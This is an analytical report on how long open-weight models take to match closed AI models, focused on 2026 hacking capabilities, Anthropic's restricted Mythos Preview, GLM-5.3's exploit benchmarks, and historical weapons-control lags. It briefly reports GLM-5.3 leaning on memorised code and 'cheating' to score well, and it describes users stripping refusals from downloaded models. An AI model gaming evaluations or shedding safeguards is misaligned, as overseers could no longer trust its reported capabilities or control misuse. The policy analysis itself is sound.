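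All these lags count only the gaps that open-weight models have already closed, which creates the same bias as averaging only the bomb projects that succeeded. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far below the best closed models at hacking. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. In the 32-step attack it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed one of its ten attempts. The 95-day lag leaves out the time open-weight models would still need to match those results. However, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer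 and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits that August.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The gap has shrunk a lot over the longer run. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and an international group of researchers released BLOOM, the first open-weight model of similar size that anyone could get, 26 months later. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By June 2024, fifteen months later, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-72B outscored a 2023 version of GPT-4 in Epoch AI's data.

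In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the time open-weight models take to match closed ones has halved with each era of AI. They start a new era whenever a closed model introduces a new way of working. Open-weight models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March 2023 to July 2024. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's models that reason at length before answering, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues count as the first reliable agent.

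Three intervals are weak evidence of a trend, and the length of the last depends on which model starts the era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. If the era started with GPT-5.2, the time to catch up would have fallen by less than a third. The middle interval is uncertain too. Raschka finds that DeepSeek-R1 matched the closed frontier of 130 days earlier when it came out in January 2025, while Cloutier and colleagues date the catch-up to an updated R1 in May.

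Dborin showed how such trends can mislead. On Artificial Analysis' main index, the lag had been falling since mid-2024, and extending that trend put it at zero on 3 December 2026. But the average lag across all 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind on a related index. Since early 2025, most careful estimates have put the lag at three to eight months, but they disagree on whether it is growing or shrinking.

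### The months before release

Each estimate starts counting when a company makes its closed model publicly available, but first possession comes earlier, because the company has the model while it tests it. If the leader holds its model for a time $h_L$ before release and the follower holds its own for $h_F$, the true window is

$$W = L + h_L - h_F$$

Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Measured from the end of training, its lead over Qwen2-72B grows from 15 months to about 22, minus however long Alibaba held its own model before release. For Anthropic's Mythos, they estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of training and the release of Fable 5, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. On this thin evidence, leaders hold their models for less time than they did in 2022, so longer safety tests can't explain why followers seem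 to catch up faster.

Outsiders can't apply the formula to most models because companies rarely say when training ended. They may also use a model internally for months without releasing it. The models behind Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptography discoveries were still unreleased in December, so any lag measured from release had not yet started.

Customers also can't use all of a closed model's capabilities, because its maker can block dangerous requests. CAISI measured the closed models' capabilities with these outer safeguards switched off. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to help develop an exploit. Users who download an open-weight model can also remove its refusals. A criminal blocked by the closed-model companies may therefore first get a capability when an open-weight model with it is released.

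### How followers catch up

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others identify what it did, reverse-engineer it and copy it. A release first shows rivals that something works. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length made it much better at hard problems, but did not publish its training method. Within about four months DeepSeek had a similar model and published both the method and the weights. As with the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, rivals knew the idea worked, and many laboratories were already publishing research on it.

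Distillation is the most disputed way for followers to catch up. A company sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves much of the work of collecting good examples, though the follower learns only what the stronger model's answers contain. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors.

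On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It is less clear how much distillation helped them. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), one American official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Individual accusations are hard to check. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and that its developer, Z.ai, did not respond. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only 54 days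 earlier, though that was perhaps enough time for the last stages of training.

Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months at most, since followers also have other ways to catch up. If it were the main reason the gap is short, a developer that kept to the American companies' terms should trail by much longer. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is consistent with that explanation. But the leading American companies sell their best models instead of publishing them, so the figures compare China's strongest teams with only those American teams that choose to publish.

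One reason the gap is short is that reaching a given level of capability takes less computing over time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Six and a half months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the same index with about one eighty-sixth as many operations. Grok 4's training may have been unusually inefficient, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for that model speculative. GPT-5, which scored a little above Kimi K2.5, took about 11 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5. These figures omit failed experiments, and if a follower distilled a stronger model, it also benefited from the computing used to train that model.

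Developers first train a base model to predict text, which is the most expensive stage, then improve it with further training on tasks and feedback, called post-training. A follower may not need to repeat the first stage for each new model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than two months after releasing GLM-5.2.

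Chips remain a bottleneck for companies that train models, and the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that most leading Chinese open-weight models from July 2025 to January 2026 were trained with 4 to 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a tenth of GPT-5's total. A chip shortage would explain the difference, but OpenAI faced no such restriction and used about the same amount to train its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, so some of the difference may reflect a choice to build models that are cheap to train.

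People who only want to use a model need far fewer chips, and they can rent them. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far. Some users will want to run a model on their own computer, where no one else can see what they do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. So once a model's weights can be downloaded, there is a second, longer delay before ordinary hardware can run a model of that ability.

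Staff take tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs. Researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral in 2023, and in December of that year it released Mixtral-8x7B, one of the best open-weight models of its time. Visiting smiths and engineers also spread tacit knowledge about guns and centrifuges, but an AI researcher can usually move to a competitor without smuggling anything.

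Theft could remove the lag altogether, because a copy of the weights works as well as the original. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Know-how is also a target. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI supercomputers. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the theft might never become public, and the thief would look like an unusually quick follower in the lag figures.

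However the first follower gets its model, openly releasing the weights lets others have it almost immediately, without having to train, distil or steal their own. AISI points out that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor its users or withdraw it. It also notes benefits, such as keeping private data on one's own machines and letting outside researchers study how a model works.

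### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months measures time, and the difference in ability that builds up in that time depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from work by METR, an American organisation that measures the length of task an AI model can complete, judged by how long it would take a human. If the length doubles every $d$ months and followers are $L$ months behind, the leader's tasks are longer by a factor of

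$$2^{L/d}$$

Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by 4.4 months and that the length of task closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the best closed model can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can. When the best closed model can manage a twelve-hour task, the best open-weight model can manage one of about seven hours.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that means the doubling time for task length has halved to 2.75 months, and open-weight models still trail by 4.4 months, the gap in task length rises to a factor of about 3. When a closed model could manage twelve-hour tasks, its open-weight rivals would then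 manage four-hour tasks, even though the lag in months had not grown.

The conversion is rough because METR studied one company and its measure of speed differs from Mozilla's doubling time. METR also calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), that OpenAI's base models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. That also points to acceleration, but nobody has a reliable way to convert it into task length.

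For a government worried about one particular skill, such as writing exploits, the size of this capability gap matters less than the lag in time. If followers trail by 4.4 months, everyone can get the skill 4.4 months after a closed model has it, however far the leaders have moved on by then. But faster progress means that dangerous skills arrive more often, and that defenders with access to closed models have a bigger advantage over attackers without it.

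The lag may not stay steady. METR thinks most of Anthropic's speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research, and a company with better models gets more of that help, which could lengthen its lead. But in Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, which would close the gap within eleven months if that rate and the leading models' rate both held. Dborin's projection that the lag would fall to zero rested on the same kind of extrapolation. METR's estimate is newer and draws on internal data, so the leaders are more likely to keep their lead than open-weight models are to catch up in 2027.

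## What happened when one AI capability was held back in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI model that could build complete, sophisticated exploits without human help, and chose not to sell it to the public. It gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic was trying to use its lead to give others an adaptation buffer, whereas most first holders of a weapon have used their lead for themselves.

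The jump over earlier models was large. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6, its February model, could turn flaws the model had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview could run code of its choice through 21 of the 41 real browser software flaws in a test called ExploitBench, while no other model could do so through any of them under the same conditions.

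Anthropic had not trained the model for security work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes the model's security skills to training in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which every leading AI company was also doing. Rivals could therefore develop similar skills by continuing to improve their models at programming, without discovering anything new about hacking.

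Glasswing's members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

### Counting the days

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finishes training Mythos (assumed date) | mid-February | about 50 days before |
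| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | 0 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, a closed model | 23 April | 16 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, a closed model with limits on hacking | 9 June | 63 |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 129 |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | about 28 August | about 143 |

GPT-5.5 came out so soon after Mythos Preview that some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with about three months for GPT-5.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5), but Epoch AI also explained why the two models had looked equal. Some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and both models were near the maximum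 score on several tests.

OpenAI had probably caught up by late June. Its newly upgraded specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, beat even Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The first rival therefore took between 16 days and about 11 weeks to catch up, depending on how close a match has to be.

These were all closed models, so their makers could refuse requests and ban customers. Fable 5 belonged to the same tier as Mythos, but Anthropic sold it with strict limits on hacking, SC Magazine UK reported. A temporary US export order also interrupted its release. People whom no AI company would knowingly serve did not get access to this capability until GLM-5.3 was released.

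Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. During those two weeks, only chosen security partners could use the model. This was in effect Z.ai's own Glasswing, lasting 14 days instead of 143. The company presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's approach. It argued that makers of open-source software and small security teams should have strong defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen reported. It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

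It isn't clear that holding back Mythos Preview lengthened the window. The 143 days, or 4.7 months, are within the usual lag of three to eight months for open-weight models. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale in April, Z.ai might have gained some time by distilling it, but Z.ai could already learn from GPT-5.5 and, for the 66 days before Z.ai's announcement, from Fable 5. Anthropic did decide who could use its model in the meantime, but the date of the first open-weight equivalent depended mostly on how quickly other companies were improving.

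The window looks a little longer when counted from the point at which Anthropic first had the capability. Cloutier and colleagues assume that training ended in mid-February, about 194 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Only Anthropic had access for the first 50 of those days, and outside defenders also had access for the rest.

### How close did GLM-5.3 come?

In Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues, who published the comparison on 29 September, concluded that the models they had warned about in April "have now arrived". They also noted that CAISI, the US government's evaluator, had assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

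Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. A finding that a free Chinese rival is powerful and poorly guarded helps the case for such rules. OpenAI was making a similar case, and its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills on 17 August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But few companies like to announce that a free download nearly matches their restricted product, so the result isn't entirely what Anthropic would have wanted.

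Its choice of test is a bigger problem than its motives. ExploitBench measures one skill, using old software flaws that were already documented. Z.ai had also trained GLM-5.3 on practice hacking tasks, although its model card calls the hacking skills "emergent" and reports that they grew faster than the company expected.

GLM-5.3 was further behind on broader measures. Barry found that its score on Epoch AI's cyber index matched the best closed models from six to seven months before its August release, or about February, before Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a security company, tested it on 13 simulated attacks that each required many connected steps. It finished three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

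Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded in every attempt at those three scenarios, it would have averaged 23 per cent. Epoch AI's June review gives average scores on Irregular's benchmark of 29 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37 per cent for Mythos 5. Assuming the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview at carrying out a whole attack. The window therefore closed after about 143 days for writing exploits but was still open for longer operations.

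Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws the testers had planted in open-source code. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the researchers examined. Irregular has seen the same in closed models. An attacker may not care whether a model remembers or reasons, but a model that relies on memory should do worse on software it has never seen.

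An experiment at Epoch AI largely avoids that objection, because it used flaws that nobody had published when Z.ai released the weights. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adds security fixes to its public source code before shipping them to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version came out. The model produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

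The $1,000 excludes preparation, which brought the total to more than $100,000, so a newcomer would pay much more than $1,000 for a first success. The same method failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Moonshot released a candidate for such a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, 211 days after the Mythos announcement.

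### What the head start bought

By Anthropic's count, Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Epoch AI's review found that the number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as good as an elite security researcher, and the security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

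It is harder to say how much of this needed Mythos Preview. The members also had up to $100 million of free computing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Aisle, a security start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

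Epoch AI concludes that the model's clear advantage was in writing exploits. Exploits still help defenders, because a working one proves that a suspected flaw is real and shows how serious it is, so people waste less time on false alarms. But the finding also means that the free computing may have contributed as much to the head start as the secret model did.

Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 per cent of these were marked as fixed.

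Anthropic's ledger probably undercounts the repairs. A large company that finds a flaw in its own product usually publishes it together with the fix, so the jump in published flaws in April and May should include many fixes that the ledger leaves out. The ledger is a better guide to open-source software, where a few volunteers may receive hundreds of reports at once. Anthropic's $4 million for such projects was small compared with its $100 million for finding flaws.

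A fix also protects nobody until users install it. Moody's puts the median time to patch flaws already under attack at 87 days, which leaves 56 of the 143 days for defenders to find a flaw and the software's maker to publish a fix. The maker had to publish by about 2 June for even half of the affected organisations to have installed the fix when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Organisations probably take longer to patch flaws that nobody is attacking yet, which would make the real deadline earlier.

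Publishing fixes also helps attackers, because each one shows them where a flaw was. Mozilla was among the companies that used Mythos Preview, but in the autumn GLM-5.3 could still write exploits for every version of Firefox by studying Mozilla's latest fixes. A one-time head start can't solve this, since the danger returns with each new fix. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to write exploits from the fixes.

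The head start also reached only the organisations that Anthropic had chosen. Axios reported that before GLM-5.3 came out, the AI company Hugging Face had used the model's predecessor to investigate a break-in because the American models refused to help. The case shows that limits on using AI for hacking also get in the way of defenders. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, though it has its own reasons to advertise that number.

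### The argument over harm

When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it warned that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, answered them on 6 October. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more attacks at a faster pace, but not new kinds of attack. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported in September that some security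 experts took a similar view of AI hacking in general and thought companies could largely control the threat with established security practices.

Two weeks later, news broke of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Researchers had found them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. The PHP Foundation planned to release a fix on 21 October, but the details got out more than six hours early, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some sites shut down while they waited for the fix. The Internet Archive went offline after seeing attacks and was back within a day. Amazon reported that attackers had been using at least one of the flaws since 17 October.

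One case supports the earlier point that rivals rediscover secrets quickly. A company that maintains its own versions of PHP heard in advance only that a problem was coming. Its staff gave a frontier model a simple instruction to look for serious flaws, and the model found the flaw that night. It had been in the code for 14 years. Somebody noticed it in 2024 without seeing how serious it was, but nobody fixed it then or during the 143-day head start.

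Other serious disclosures came in the same weeks, and people began to call the month "Black October". *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers used the PHP flaws to get password data and login secrets from a European government body, with signs that they were using AI agents. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a separate case in which ransomware criminals used AI to run break-ins, approving its steps themselves, and targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

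Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, partly took back his claim on 30 October. He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, though he thought it suited people who, like him, had already expected difficulty. He gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a new period of instability rather than a catastrophe. He still thought the strongest warnings were exaggerated, because an exploit is only one of several things an attacker needs. The Firefox exploits, for example, worked only on people who visited the attacker's website.

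The events of October are a poor test of Lambert's original claim, because a closed model that anyone could pay to use found the PHP flaws, which would have come to light even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3. The flaws are better evidence against a claim Lambert did not make, that closed models are safe because their makers control access to them. OpenAI's controls can block a customer who wants an exploit, but defenders pay for the model to find flaws so they can fix them, and the same findings help any attacker who learns of them.

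His critics could also say that investigators would often miss GLM-5.3's part in an attack. Running the model on a private computer leaves no record with Z.ai, so a lack of cases traced to it proves little. But a disaster on the scale Wiblin described would be visible whichever model caused it. Nothing like that had happened by early October, more than five weeks after the weights became public, and the wave of attacks that followed shut down websites for hours or days but no power grids.

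Figures from November fit Lambert's picture of an acceleration, though not a harmless one. By the middle of the month, the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, while the share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The steady share suggests that attackers were not simply exploiting whatever AI found, since it should then have risen as exploits became easier to write. But a constant share of a doubled total still means about twice as many exploited flaws. The percentage also gives a flaw in an obscure program the same weight as one in PHP.

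## How long have controls taken to arrive, for weapons and for AI?

Open-weight models matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits within 143 days. Whether governments could have done much in that time depends on how fast they usually act. One way to measure this is the control lag, the time from first possession of a capability (or first use, where nobody knows when possession began) to the first working control:

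$$C = t_c - t(0)$$

Here $t_c$ is the date when a rule takes effect and at least some of the states it covers change what they do. If $C$ is shorter than $W(n)$, the control arrives before the $n$th follower.

### Gas, germs and the bomb

A rule against gas came almost sixteen years before the weapon. Germany had accepted a declaration, signed at The Hague in 1899, against projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in 1915, its soldiers released gas from cylinders instead of firing shells, so the declaration did not work as a control.

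After the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but let states keep making and storing them. Italy had joined the protocol but still used gas in Ethiopia from 1935. The main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, but they all held large stocks, so fear of retaliation explains their restraint at least as well as the treaty does. A ban on possessing chemical weapons, checked by inspectors, took effect only in 1997.

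| Weapon and starting date | Control | Agreed | In force | Years from start to force | Years until a second state had the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship, 1906 | Washington Naval Treaty, limits on numbers and size | 1922 | 1923 | 17 | 3 |
| Poison gas, 1915 | Geneva Protocol, ban on use | 1925 | 1928 | 13 | 0.4 |
| Poison gas, 1915 | Chemical Weapons Convention, ban on possession | 1993 | 1997 | 82 | 0.4 |
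| Biological weapons, about 1915 | Biological Weapons Convention, ban on possession | 1972 | 1975 | about 60 | not known |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspections | 1956 | 1957 | 12 | 4 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1970 | 25 | 4 |

The biological date is the roughest, and refers to German agents who infected horses and mules during the First World War. Governments negotiated the 1972 convention fairly quickly, partly because the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 after officials judged them of little military use. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme after joining, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992.

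In every case with a known window, the control arrived after the second state had the weapon, usually many years after. A late control can still be useful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the first bomb, when about six states had one. That was too late for $W(1)$ but well before $W(9)$, since the tenth state, North Korea, did not carry out its first test until 2006.

These lags are also shorter than those for weapons in general, because the table leaves out weapons that never got a treaty. Stealth aircraft have gone 43 years without one. The 1987 Missile Technology Control Regime, which is not a treaty, came 43 years after the V-2.

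### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States proposed international control of the atomic bomb while it was still the only country that had it. Early in 1946, advisers to the State Department suggested an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. A state caught running its own plant would then have no innocent explanation. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose as his delegate, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, eleven months after the first test.

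Baruch added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, and discuss inspection afterwards. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

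The Baruch Plan failed even though there was still time for an agreement, as the American monopoly had two years and eight months left. Because of the monopoly, only two governments needed to agree, but the Soviet Union would have had to stop its project and open its mines and factories while the United States kept its bombs. Even after disposing of them, the Americans would still have known how to make more. The first Soviet reactor had started up less than a week before the vote, and foreign inspectors would have learned how close Stalin was to a bomb and where to aim an attack. The Americans had little reason to offer better terms, since many of them expected the monopoly to last for years.

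### Keeping the window open by force

A state that can't get an agreement might attack its rival before the rival has the weapon. In the month Baruch presented his plan, Truman wrote himself a note that began "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand" and went on to propose dropping one on Stalin. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) uses the puzzle of why he never tried it to illustrate a mathematical model of when the spread of a weapon causes a war.

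In the model, two states divide something worth 1 in each period. State A has the new weapon and state B does not. A would win a war with probability $p_{10}$ now, and with the lower probability $p_{11}$ once B has the weapon too. A war costs A $c_A$ and B $c_B$ in every later period. In each period of peace, B has a chance $\lambda$ of getting the weapon. Both states value the next period at a fraction $\delta$ of the present one.

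B's difficulty is that it can't bind itself. It can offer A everything today, but once it has the weapon it will demand a larger share, and A knows this. Rearranged, Bas and Coe's condition for A to attack is

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\lambda\,\big[(p_{10}-p_{11})-(c_A+c_B)\big] > (1-p_{10})+c_A$$

The left side is what A protects by fighting. It equals the loss of power A expects minus the total cost of the war, weighted by how likely the loss is and how much A cares about the future. The right side is what A gives up by fighting now instead of taking B's best offer.

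Suppose A's chance of winning would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 once B had the weapon, war costs each side 0.1, and $\delta$ is 0.9. A then attacks if B's chance of getting the weapon is above one in nine per period. If war costs each side 0.2, A never attacks, even if B is certain to have the weapon in the next period, because the combined cost of 0.4 equals the drop in A's chance of winning.

Bas and Coe cite the Musket Wars in New Zealand as a war that fits. In the early nineteenth century, European ships sold muskets to the northern Maori tribes, who could expect other tribes to get them soon. The northerners attacked while their advantage lasted, and almost thirty years of fighting killed or displaced a large part of the population. The motive is inferred from the timing, however, and Bas and Coe offer little direct evidence of what the northern tribes thought about the future.

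The Soviet case depends on a second version of the model, in which $\lambda$ rises as B's project advances. A then does best to put off war until B is close to success. If B makes faster progress than A expects, A misses its chance to attack. That gives B a strong reason to hide its progress, which is one more reason Stalin would not have wanted Baruch's inspectors.

American analysts thought 1953 was the most likely year for a first Soviet bomb, so on this account Truman was waiting, and the Soviet test of 1949 surprised him. Other scholars say the United States was too weak for war, because it had sent most of its army home, had few bombs and did not know where the Soviet plants were. Bas and Coe reply that the country rebuilt its forces in about two years after 1950, and could have done so earlier if it had thought the matter urgent. Still other scholars say American leaders and voters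 found an unprovoked attack on millions of civilians morally unacceptable.

The dates make this only partly convincing. Rearming would have taken two years and analysts expected a Soviet bomb in mid-1953, so Truman could have waited until 1951 to start. But the analysts also gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date, and to be ready by then he would have had to start in mid-1948. He did not, so he either accepted a known risk or did not intend to fight. He also did not attack just after the Soviet test, when Stalin could have had at most a few bombs. Bas and Coe reply that the Soviets had delayed the test until they had material for more. They concede that they can't tell from their model whether the high cost of war was enough to stop Truman or whether he also had to believe that the Soviet bomb was years away.

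Bas and Coe developed the argument in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), where a state sees its rival's progress only imperfectly. It may then be surprised by the rival's bomb, as Truman was, or attack a programme that was not close to producing one. The strikes on Iran's enrichment plants are the latest use of force to keep nuclear weapons in few hands. The attackers could expect far less retaliation than Truman could from Stalin, which in the model makes an attack more likely. Bas and Coe note that a limited strike demands less of the attacker than a full war, but that the attacker may have to repeat it, as the United States and Israel did in 2026.

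The threat of force also affects whether the two sides can reach a deal. Bas and Coe conclude that a state will give up its programme by agreement only if it would otherwise face costly conflict, and that such deals are most likely when the programme has barely begun or is nearly complete. The Soviet project was at an early enough stage for a deal in 1946, but the American army was going home, so Stalin risked little by refusing one.

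### The AI measures of 2026

American officials responded to Mythos Preview faster than governments had responded to gas or the bomb. President Trump signed an order on AI security 56 days after Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out about 143 days after the announcement. The table also counts from that date.

| Measure | Made public | Takes effect | Days between | Days from 7 April to effect |
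|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government access before release | 2 June | final on 3 August, start date not public | at least 62 | at least 118 |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | 12 June | 0 | 66 |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | 31 December and 31 January 2027 | 93 and 124 | 268 and 299 |
| Paris Call | 9 November | no deadline | – | – |
| UN framework | 23 November | by November 2027, if states agree | about 365 | about 595 |

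The export order was by far the fastest control to arrive. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders. Three days later, the company received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

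Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the administration said it feared hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. On 26 June the administration let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

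The government could act within three days of the release because it already had the legal power and needed nobody's agreement. It could also reverse the order in 18 days. The order covered one company, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. The same kind of order would not have worked on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download.

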